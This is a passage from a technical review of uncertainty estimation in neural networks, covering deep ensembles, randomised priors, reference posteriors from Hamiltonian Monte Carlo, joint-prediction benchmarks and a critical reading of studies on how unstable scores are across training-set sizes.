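For neural networks, Osband and colleagues prefer a related method called randomised priors. Each ensemble member adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random network, and training fits the sum to the data. Because the fixed networks differ, the members' predictions differ where there are no data. Without the fixed networks, an ensemble trained only on zero rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives an agent no reason to explore.

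Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, keep the penalty but leave out the label noise, and call the result anchored ensembling. Member m minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\,(\theta_i-a_{m,i})^2$$

where s_i² is the prior variance of weight i and a_{m,i} is that member's random draw from the prior, its anchor. Assuming that the prior and the likelihood of the weights are both normal, they prove that the weights have the right average but generally too little variance. In the linear example, the variance of w₁ is the square of the correct value, 0.082 instead of 0.286. For weights that the data do not affect, such as w₂, the variance is exactly right. It is also right when weights are perfectly correlated. Pearce and colleagues argue that both conditions hold to some extent in neural networks,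 which often have more weights than the data can determine.

A third result concerns infinitely wide networks. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use a theory in which a very wide network trained on squared error behaves like a linear model. If f₀ is the random function that a network computes before training, the trained network is

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

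X and Y are the training inputs and outcomes. The tangent kernel Θ describes how a training step at one input changes the prediction at another. The second term corrects f₀ so that it passes through the data, and the members differ only because their f₀ differ.

This would give posterior samples if f₀ varied as Θ describes, but f₀ lacks the variance that Θ attributes to training the layers before the last. He et al. add a fixed random function to each member to supply this variance. The average prediction stays the same and the spread can only grow, so a standard ensemble in this limit is overconfident compared with the corrected one. If the labels are noisy, posterior sampling also requires adding noise to them and penalising distance from the starting weights.

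In tests on flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on new flights that resembled the training data, but better on flights further from it in time. The two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, so a more faithful posterior did not guarantee better behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues more broadly against treating ordinary disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. It proves that disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty when the training objective determines the prediction, and otherwise reflects the noise in the starting weights, at a scale set by a training setting. The linear example shows both cases with the same data. Weight decay removes all disagreement. Without it, reducing the starting variance from 1 to 0.01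 reduces the disagreement at (0, 1) by the same factor. Disagreement can still identify unfamiliar inputs, but its size needs to be checked against real errors.

### Vanishing disagreement in large models

Averaging an ensemble's predictions helps only if its members make different errors. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement between members collapses as models become larger, in networks ranging from simple ones to image models such as Vision Transformers. He proposes that this happens because a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones, so each member has averaged away much of its own randomness.

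Suppose every large network averages K subnetworks, whose errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2. The variance between large networks is then 0.8/K, or 0.08 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 100. Some of this decline reflects a real improvement, because averaging makes each network more accurate. But the error that all the subnetworks share keeps its variance of 0.2, and disagreement between the large networks does not measure it. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into varied sub-models.

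*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds very little disagreement even among networks of ordinary size when they process graphs, such as road networks. These networks repeatedly smooth information over neighbouring points, which limits how much their functions can differ. Even under distribution shift, where errors grew, the ensembles improved the NLL by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better NLL, so the networks' agreement was not justified.

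*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies a simpler model of ensembles, in which each member draws its own random features and fits them to the same training set. Only the features differ between members, so the spread of their predictions can only measure how much the prediction depends on the choice of features.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) argues that much of the benefit of an ensemble is available with fewer resources. If so, better scores alone do not show that disagreement between the networks is informative, because pooling networks also improves accuracy.

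By contrast, Fort and colleagues found that the advantage of separate starts over sampling around one solution was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks. But their measure divides disagreement by the error rate, so it can rise even when disagreement falls.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses the worry about collapse more directly. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement, and an invisible part, which the ensemble misses. Disagreement falls in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement, which is a gradual decline rather than a collapse, at least in language models. The invisible part falls faster, so ensembles capture a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty as models get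 larger. Estimates of the invisible part are less certain, because they depend on the loss that would remain even with a perfect model.

### The cost of separate training

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training computation, memory and storage of one network. A network with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five takes up about 2 gigabytes. The training runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

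An ensemble of five networks needs five forward passes per prediction, compared with the 50 that Zhan and colleagues used for Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by backprop. The ensemble can therefore use less compute overall, including training, if it makes enough predictions.

Each extra member also helps less as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten, so going from one network to five gave 88% of the improvement of going from one to ten.

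Some versions reduce computation or memory by sharing training runs or weights. Snapshot ensembles save several networks from one run, but these tend to stay near the same solution. BatchEnsemble gives all members one weight matrix and multiplies its entries by a member-specific pattern that takes few numbers to store. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. But Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which the members computed nearly identical functions, so they showed little of the disagreement that the method needs.

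Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG method instead uses more computation for prediction. It fits a normal distribution around each separately trained solution and samples 20 networks from each distribution. It takes no longer to train than a standard ensemble, and its NLL on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images was significantly better. With five solutions, however, each prediction takes 100 passes instead of five.

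## Experiments in which the right uncertainty is known

Ordinary data usually contain one outcome for each input, so nobody can check whether the predictive distribution at that input is correct. At the wind farm, one method might predict a noise variance of 4 plus a variance of 0.67 between its networks, while another predicts a noise variance of 4.67 and no variance between networks. If both report a single normal distribution with the same mean, they get the same NLL, CRPS and coverage, even though only the first method's prediction implies that more data would reduce the uncertainty.

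Researchers therefore use problems with known answers. If they generate the data themselves, they know the true mean and noise at every input. With a small enough network or enough computing power, they can sample almost exactly from the posterior and compare it with methods that need less computation. They can also generate many training sets from the same process, train a network on each, and measure how much the predictions vary. These approaches can give different answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that model uncertainty has no ground truth, because it depends on the model and its assumptions. Even an exact posterior is correct only for a particular architecture and prior.

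### Small networks with a reference posterior

The usual way to obtain a reference posterior is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Follow its path in many small steps, using the gradient of the loss on the whole training set.
3. Accept or reject the end point by a rule that corrects for the errors of the finite steps.
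4. Record the weights and repeat.

If this procedure runs for long enough, the recorded weights are samples from the posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, used such samples to judge ten methods that need less computation. Their regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and they gave every method the true noise variance, so the methods differed only in their uncertainty about the mean.

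The first regression problem was the curve y = 0.1x³ with a noise variance of 0.25. The training inputs lay between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, and the test inputs covered the whole range, including the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation had a better test log-likelihood than the reference posterior (−0.25 against −0.42; higher is better), although its 95% intervals were much too narrow, with an average width of 2.01 instead of 3.09. The narrow intervals suited the data because the true curve passes smoothly through the gap, but they understated the uncertainty implied by the stated model and prior.

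The second problem used a wavier curve and put two training points in the middle region. There the reference posterior suited the data better.

| Method | Log-likelihood, first problem | Interval width, first problem | Log-likelihood, second problem | Coverage of 95% intervals, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| Bayes by backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
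| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 60% |
| Ensemble of 500 networks | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |

On the first problem, dropout and the ensemble beat the reference posterior by being overconfident. Coverage could not be used to detect this because every method's intervals contained all the test outcomes. Typical errors (0.12 to 0.29) were smaller than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5, which suggests that the test outcomes contained no added noise.

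Average interval width can also mislead. The intervals from Bayes by backprop were slightly wider than the reference on average, yet Yao and colleagues describe its predictive distribution as having too little variance. Both can be true if the intervals are too wide near the data and too narrow in the gap, where Foong and colleagues' theorem limits the variance of networks with one hidden layer.

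On the second problem, the scores matched the quality of the approximation more closely, but still imperfectly. The black-box alpha method had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble (−5.41 against −6.65), even though its typical error was twice as large. All the methods except the ensemble and one sampling method underestimated the uncertainty where data were sparse.

The ranking also changed with the task. On a two-class problem that suited the reference model, the reference log-likelihood was −0.34. Bayes by backprop came closest with −0.43, followed by the ensemble with −0.60 and dropout with −0.85.

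### A near-exact posterior for an image network

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and ran three separate chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the training set, or about 61 million passes for the whole run.

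They compared the result with methods that need less computation, using two measures, agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and the reference's, averaged over the images. If the reference gives two classes 70% and 30%, and the method gives them 90% and 10%, the total variation for that image is 0.2.

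| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The first row is a practical upper limit, since even the reference chains did not agree perfectly. The ensemble came closer to this limit than mean-field variational inference, which uses the same family of distributions as Bayes by backprop. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that ensembles approximate Bayesian prediction, though the ensemble again had 50 members. Some of the gap may also reflect accuracy, because a classifier that makes more mistakes will disagree with the reference more often. Izmailov and colleagues did not test Monte Carlo dropout.

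A method could be close to the posterior without being well calibrated. The ensemble and mean-field inference had the best calibration curves. The reference was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied.

Nobody can prove that the chains found the whole posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a region containing most of its probability could remain undiscovered. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, pooling the chains gave almost the same variance as a single chain, which is a good sign, but some individual weights clearly had different distributions in different chains. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* avoids sampling by allowing only a discrete set of values for the inner-layer weights. The predictive distribution is then exactly a mixture of normal distributions, but only for this special kind of network.

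### Predicting one outcome or ten

All the scores so far measure predictions of one outcome at a time. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, argue that decisions often depend on joint predictions, which give probabilities to several outcomes together. They compare a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, each with 50% probability. Both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads on a single flip, but the chance of two heads in two flips is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other.

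The difference grows with the number of flips. If the second coin has two heads, a forecaster who treats ten flips as independent gives ten heads a probability of 1 in 1,024, for a loss of 6.93. A forecaster who knows that the coin is one of the two kinds gives ten heads a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. After one flip, both have a loss of 0.69.

The same effect matters for totals in regression. For example, ten wind speeds measured under the same conditions might each have a noise variance of 4 and share a variance of 0.67 from uncertainty about the mean. The noise partly cancels in their sum, but an error in the mean affects all ten values. The variance of the sum is 10 × 4 + 100 × 0.67 = 107, which gives a standard deviation of 10.3. If the full variance of 4.67 were independent noise, the standard deviation would be only 6.8. The split makes no difference to a single forecast,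 because its variance is 4.67 either way.

The testbed generates its problems from random neural networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Each network's output gives the true probabilities of two classes. A temperature setting controls how noisy the labels are. The training sets contain between 1 and 1,000 examples. Because the true probabilities are known, the loss can be the KL divergence from them to the predicted probabilities.

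| Method | Loss for one outcome | Loss for ten joint outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout, Bayes by backprop and the ordinary ensemble were no better than one well-tuned network at predicting either single outcomes or ten outcomes together. A single network treats the outcomes as independent, so its expected loss for ten is ten times its loss for one, or about 1.3. The three methods all had losses close to this figure, so they captured very little of the dependence between outcomes.

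Randomised priors, which add a fixed random network to each ensemble member, cut the joint loss by a quarter without changing the loss for one outcome. They helped mainly with small training sets, where an ordinary ensemble's members may agree too much. Langevin sampling did best. It needs less computation than the related Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but still took orders of magnitude more than the other methods. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) later obtained better joint predictions with less computation by attaching a small extra network to an ordinary one.

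Osband and colleagues tested whether joint predictions matter in practice by using the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 options with unknown rewards. At each step, the program drew one plausible network and took the option with the highest predicted reward under that network. After 50,000 steps, methods with a lower joint loss had a much smaller shortfall in reward compared with always choosing the best option. The shortfall did not correlate significantly with the loss for one outcome.

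The testbed favours a single network in some respects. The researchers tuned every method on the same type of problem, and the networks that made the predictions had the same architecture as those that generated the data. The results for joint predictions held up when the researchers changed the generator's activation function or width. Rankings on single outcomes were less robust, and sometimes reversed when the generator was very different. The testbed covers only classification, so it does not test variance heads.

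### Known noise and repeated training sets

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) tests variance heads on a synthetic regression problem. The noise variance is x⁴, so the standard deviation is 0.04 at x = 0.2 and 0.81 at x = 0.9. The true mean swings up and down more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is simple after that. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty at low x and mostly noise at high x.

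A deep ensemble did the opposite on the left, overestimating the aleatoric uncertainty and underestimating the epistemic uncertainty. Its members smoothed over the swings, so their variance heads fitted the resulting errors as noise. The members also made similar errors, so their predictions differed little.

To measure how much the predictions should vary, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each, from different random starts. The variance of a predicted mean f(x) then splits into two parts:

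$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f(x)\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_\gamma[f(x)\mid D]\big)$$

Here D is the training set, and γ is the random initial weights and the order of the examples. The first term is the variation between networks trained on the same data, and the second is the variation due to the data. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can estimate only the first term, as in the linear example with two weights. The other methods that Jiménez and colleagues tested, including ensembles trained on bootstrap resamples, also gave estimates below the total.

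How much an ensemble misses depends on the size of the second term, the variation due to the choice of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) estimates both terms by resampling real datasets, including CIFAR-10, and finds that randomness in training contributes more than the choice of data. The ensembles' estimates of the training contribution were about 90% of the right size and had a correlation of about 0.95 with it. The two studies agree on what ensembles measure but differ on how serious the omission is. Resampling one dataset is a weaker test than drawing fresh ones. Neither term includes errors that every retrained network shares, such as the missed swings.

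Dropout does badly on a simpler test of whether the spread widens where data are missing. Djupskås and colleagues extended their one-dimensional experiment to a surface with a hole in the training data. They gave the dropout network 10,000 points and a Gaussian process 500, so that both fitted the observed region about equally well. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the hole, but the dropout network's variance was nearly constant, even though its errors there were large. In a one-dimensional comparison in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021), dropout was the only method that did not closely follow a Gaussian process.

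Experiments can also check whether uncertainty changes correctly as data are added. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, most methods became less uncertain as the training set grew. Dropout's uncertainty stayed about the same in regression, as expected from Osband's objection to a fixed dropout rate, but fell in classification. Under Bayes' rule, processing the data in two batches gives the same posterior as processing them all at once. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, report that variational inference and three other common approximations violate this kind of consistency and lose information from old data when new data arrive.

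### Noise declared in the inputs

Measuring instruments often have a known error. A barometer, for example, may be accurate to within one unit. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich asked whether Bayesian networks would use this information. Their networks take both the measured values and the standard deviations of the measurement errors as inputs. If the declared error grows, the prediction should become less certain. For example, if two classes meet at 0 and the measured value is 1, the true value has a 98% chance of being positive when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only a 69% chance when it is 2.

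They trained classifiers on two interlocking half-moons of points with the declared noise set at 0.2, then raised it to as much as 2 at test time. Ensembles and Flipout, the version of Bayes by backprop with less noisy gradients, became clearly less confident, while dropout's confidence hardly changed. The same happened with small pictures of clothing. In regression, dropout again gave large uncertainties that barely changed, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose with the declared noise. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Flipout in regression.

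When the training data included five noise levels, most of the classifiers stopped responding to the declared noise, which may be the correct solution to the task. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich describe feeding the original, uncorrupted data point into the first set of inputs and changing only the second, which declares the noise. The declared noise then has no bearing on the label, so a well-trained network should ignore it. Networks trained with a single noise level had no examples from which to learn what a higher level means, so their response to one was extrapolation. The experiment shows which methods become less confident when an input leaves its usual range. A test of whether they handle measurement error correctly would need measured values that contain the declared errors.

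### When the reference posterior predicts badly

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added noise. The reference posterior averaged 70.9% accuracy, no better than a single network at 71.0%. Mean-field inference reached 75.4% and the ensemble 77.0%. Among the sampling methods that need less computation, those closer to the reference on ordinary images tended to do worse on corrupted ones.

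The reference was, however, slightly better than the ensemble at giving lower confidence to images from other datasets. It ranked a random house-number photograph as less certain than a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. Making the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, as in the cold posterior effect, greatly improved the reference's accuracy on corrupted images. On ordinary images, Izmailov and colleagues found this necessary only when training used artificially altered copies of the images.

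A posterior gives the best average predictions if the model and prior describe how the data arise, but corrupted images break that assumption. An ensemble's distance from the reference therefore measures approximation error, not how well the ensemble will predict. Yao and colleagues found the same problem without any corruption. The exact posterior scored worse than a poor approximation because the prior allowed too much variation.

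The experiments are also limited by network size. Even the largest networks are small by current standards, and the disagreement between ensemble members changes with size. Synthetic data also leave out difficulties such as mislabelled examples and missing inputs. The main advantage of synthetic data is that researchers can draw as many new training sets as they like, which is why Zhan and colleagues include one synthetic dataset with a known generating process among their six.

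## Retraining the methods many times at different sample sizes

Papers on uncertainty estimation often report one score per method from one training run, but a different training set or random start would have given a different score. Zhan and colleagues measured this variation by retraining each method 50 times at each of nine sample sizes.

### Fifty training sets at each size

Their experiment uses six regression datasets: Kin8nm (the movements of a simulated robot arm), Protein (protein structures), Tetouan (electricity use in a Moroccan city), Seoul Bike (demand for rental bicycles), Make Regression (nearly linear data generated by a software library) and a synthetic dataset whose noise varies with the input. They set aside 30% of each dataset as a fixed test set. From the rest, they drew training sets of 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, 50 of each size. They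 trained every method from scratch on each training set and recorded its average CRPS on the test set.

Every network had two hidden layers of 64 units, so a network for a dataset with eight inputs had 4,866 weights. Counting the five networks in each ensemble, the comparison required training about 21,600 networks. Another method, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training. It often failed on small training sets, so Zhan and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

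Because the test set is fixed, almost all the variation in a method's score comes from training. Each run changed both the examples and the starting weights, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Jiménez and colleagues separated them by training several networks on each dataset. The training sets also overlap more as they grow. A set of 2,000 uses 35% of the Kin8nm examples available for training, which would lower the measured variance of a simple average by 35%.

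If more data steadily make a score more reliable, its variance v across runs should fall roughly as a power of the sample size n:

$$v_n \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log v_n \approx \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales. With α = 1, four times as much data gives a quarter of the variance and half the standard deviation. Zhan and colleagues fitted this line to the nine variances for each method and dataset. They report R², the share of the variation in log variance explained by the line. For dropout on Kin8nm, α was 1.30 and R² was 0.97, so ten times as much data divided the variance by about 20.

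### Peaks in the middle of the range

The clearest irregularity appeared on Kin8nm. The table gives the mean CRPS and its standard deviation over the 50 runs.

| Training examples | Single variance network | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayes by backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.03 |
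| 200 | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.53 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.26 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.00 |

With 500 examples, the single variance network did slightly worse on average than with 10, and the standard deviation of its scores was more than 30 times that of dropout. The size of the scores suggests that Zhan and colleagues scaled the outcomes to a variance of about 1. On that scale, predicting a standard normal distribution for every input scores about 0.56 on normally distributed outcomes. At n = 500, the single network was therefore worse on average than this constant prediction, and the ensemble was barely better. By 2,000 examples, the four methods scored almost the same.

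On Seoul Bike, the peak was at 100 examples, where the single network scored 0.95 ± 0.48 and the ensemble 1.11 ± 0.56, compared with 0.51 ± 0.03 for dropout and 0.55 ± 0.04 for Bayes by backprop. On Tetouan, the problem started at 20 examples and lasted until about 100.

The Kin8nm peak stayed at 500 examples when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 runs. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, provides a better check. The group trained networks of the same design on Kin8nm, again 50 times per size. At n = 500 the ensemble scored 0.54 ± 0.15, almost exactly as before. The single network scored 0.56 ± 0.19, which is still erratic but much better than the earlier 0.83 ± 0.34. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and some unreported detail of the set-up probably affects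 the height of the peak.

The R² values show how regularly the variance fell on each dataset.

| Dataset | Single variance network | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayes by backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Kin8nm | 0.158 | 0.335 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Protein | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.338 |
| Make Regression | 0.838 | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.957 |
| Tetouan | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
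| Seoul Bike | 0.530 | 0.453 | 0.991 | 0.979 |

R² is a crude way to find peaks. It was 0.825 for the single network on Tetouan, even though the scores there were among the most erratic in the study. The value was high because the large fall in variance at bigger sample sizes dominates the fit.

Zhan and colleagues also label each trajectory as monotone or not, but inconsistently. They count dropout's trajectory on Protein as monotone, even though its standard deviation doubled from 0.03 to 0.06 between 100 and 200 examples. Their definition makes an exception when the largest variance occurs at the smallest sample size, which would cover this case, but it would also cover the single network on Protein, which they label non-monotone. The tables of scores are more reliable than either summary.

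### How far one run can mislead

To show the risk of relying on a single run, Zhan and colleagues repeatedly picked one of the 50 runs at random and compared its CRPS with the average of all 50. The typical relative error is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the single network on Kin8nm, it peaked at 40.4%, and only 14% of the picks fell within 10% of the average. Averaging about 17 runs would reduce the error to 10%. Dropout's worst relative error on the same data was 9.7%, at n = 10.

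On Tetouan, the single network's average error reached 77.3% at 20 examples, but none of the 50 runs came within 10% of that average. The median and the share of very bad runs would be more informative.

The direct methods have their highest reported errors on Seoul Bike at n = 100, where the error is 93.6% for the single network and 91.4% for the ensemble. These figures conflict with the paper's table of scores, in which standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.56 around means of 0.95 and 1.11 give errors of about 50%. The error is large either way, but the published numbers for this dataset cannot all describe the same 50 runs.

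Zhan and colleagues present the variance at each sample size as a reliable indicator of single-run error, with rank correlations of 0.966 to 0.998 on the five non-synthetic datasets. A high correlation is almost inevitable because the relative error is calculated by dividing the square root of that variance by the mean. The correlation was weaker for NLL (0.451 to 0.854) and for coverage (−0.161 to 0.850). Both can average near zero, and dividing by such a small number makes the relative error meaningless.

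### Two exceptions to the pattern

The largest error in the study came from an implicit method, Bayes by backprop, which scored 2.50 ± 14.09 on Protein with 200 examples, a relative error of 560.5%. One failed run could explain this. If 49 runs scored about 0.5 and one scored about 100, the mean would be 2.5 and the standard deviation 14.1. A smaller failure occurred at 20 examples. Without those two sample sizes, R² rises from 0.338 to 0.979.

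Zhan and colleagues call these failures episodic and treat them separately from the peaks of the direct methods. This is reasonable because the single network's scores on Kin8nm were spread widely, whereas one failed run among 50 leaves the other 49 close together. For someone who trains only once, though, a 2% chance of a useless model is also a kind of instability, and they would need a validation set to detect it.

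On Make Regression, the two groups of methods hardly differed. The worst relative errors were 22.1% for the single network, 25.1% for the ensemble, 26.4% for dropout and 25.1% for Bayes by backprop, all at 10 or 20 examples. Zhan and colleagues attribute the similarity to the nearly linear signal, which makes the mean easy to fit from any starting point.

The synthetic dataset produced no peaks either, which they take as a sign that the instability comes from the structure of real-world data. This is doubtful because their main example, Kin8nm, is itself simulated. The instability may depend more on how curved and complicated the function is than on whether the data are real-world data.

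### Is the loss to blame?

Zhan and colleagues propose two causes that reinforce each other. Research on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or dataset grows, suggests that a network may be especially sensitive to its starting weights at intermediate sample sizes. The NLL may then amplify small differences through the feedback loop that Seitzer and colleagues described, in which badly fitted points get a large predicted variance and lose influence on the mean.

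They tested the second cause by changing how they trained the single network on Kin8nm. From the restarts, they kept the network with the best CRPS on validation data. For beta-NLL, which weakens the effect of the predicted variance on the training of the mean, they used β = 0.5.

| Training of the single network | R² | Variance fell steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL, 500 passes through the data | 0.158 | No |
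| Best of five restarts | 0.543 | No |
| Best of ten restarts | 0.583 | No |
| Ordinary NLL, 2,000 passes | 0.511 | No |
| Beta-NLL | 0.950 | Yes |

Beta-NLL also raised R² from 0.825 to 0.989 on Tetouan and from 0.530 to 0.976 on Seoul Bike. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the loss contributes to the peaks, because the architecture and data stayed the same. Longer training failed, even though Jordahn and colleagues generally saw no harm from the NLL once the mean had converged.

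The test covered only single networks, so extending the remedy to ensembles is an extrapolation, though a plausible one because their members use the same loss. R² measures how regularly the variance falls, so a method could score well on it even if its intervals were far too narrow. The test also lacked a network trained on squared error alone, which would have shown whether ordinary overfitting produces a peak without a variance head.

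Beta-NLL reduces two imbalances in the ordinary NLL loss, so its success does not show which one was the problem. Under the NLL, points with a large predicted variance have too little influence on the mean, while points with a collapsed variance have too much. At a variance of 0.001, the lower limit that Zhan and colleagues set during training, the NLL multiplies an error by 1,000 and beta-NLL multiplies it by about 32.

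The companion paper's results suggest that the single network's predicted variance collapsed. Zhan and colleagues report that its 90% intervals on the synthetic data had an average width of 0.000 for training sizes up to 200. A variance at the lower limit of 0.001 would give a width of 0.10, so the limit evidently did not apply at prediction time.

However, collapse alone does not easily explain the high CRPS. As the predicted variance shrinks to zero, CRPS approaches the absolute error, so the penalty for collapse is mild. CRPS grows without limit as the predicted variance increases. A network could have both faults. Suppose 94% of test points have almost no predicted variance and an absolute error of 0.4, while the other 6% have a variance of 1,000, the upper limit during training. The average CRPS would be about 0.82, close to the Kin8nm peak, and most intervals would still be far too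 narrow. Reporting the error of the mean separately from the predicted variances would show how much each contributes to the high CRPS.

The Seoul Bike ensemble scores hint that some variances were huge. An equal mixture of forecasts cannot have a higher CRPS than the average of its members, yet the ensembles scored worse than single networks at both 100 examples (1.11 against 0.95) and 200 (0.94 against 0.78). Differences of this size could be due to chance. Alternatively, the code may have replaced each mixture with a single normal distribution, which lets one member's huge variance widen the whole forecast. If four members have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the fifth has 10, and all five means are exactly right, the members average a CRPS of 0.49 but the single normal distribution scores 1.05.

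### Did the dropout networks have variance heads too?

The comparison between direct and implicit methods depends on whether the dropout and Bayes by backprop networks had variance outputs. The methods section and appendix of Zhan and colleagues' paper conflict on this. According to the appendix and the companion paper, every network had two outputs, but neither paper links to code that would settle the question.

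If the dropout networks had no trained variance output, the results fit the proposed explanation, because the methods that avoid the NLL's feedback loop also avoid the peaks. If they did have one, they stayed stable despite training on much the same loss as the single network, and regularisation would be the more likely explanation. Random masks and the KL penalty both make it harder for a network to fit every training point exactly, whereas the single network had only a very weak weight decay of 0.00001. The practical advice would then be to regularise networks that have a variance output, rather than to avoid using one.

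As further support for their explanation, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four two-class datasets, scored the methods by Brier score, and saw no peaks and no split between direct and implicit methods. This fits their explanation, because classifiers have no variance head. But the Brier score also has an upper limit, so a few very bad predictions cannot inflate it as they can inflate CRPS. The classification result would look much the same if the regression peaks came from a few extreme forecasts, whatever their cause.

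### Steady scores and poor coverage

The companion paper also reports coverage, so stability can be compared directly with calibration. The table shows the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals at the largest training size for each dataset. The Energy dataset covers the heating needs of buildings, Concrete covers the strength of concrete, and Yacht covers the resistance of sailing hulls.

| Dataset and training size | Single variance network | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayes by backprop |
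|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 500 | 4% | 56% | 84% | 77% |
| Energy, 200 | 2% | 81% | 92% | 86% |
| Concrete, 500 | 11% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| Kin8nm, 500 | 20% | 69% | 85% | 72% |
| Yacht, 100 | 0% | 89% | 76% | 80% |

On synthetic data, the single network's variance fell almost perfectly along a power law in the first paper (R² = 0.998), but in the second, on similar data, its 90% intervals covered at most 5% of outcomes. Bayes by backprop was stable on Kin8nm at 100 examples, with a CRPS of 0.48 ± 0.03, but its intervals covered only 32% of outcomes.

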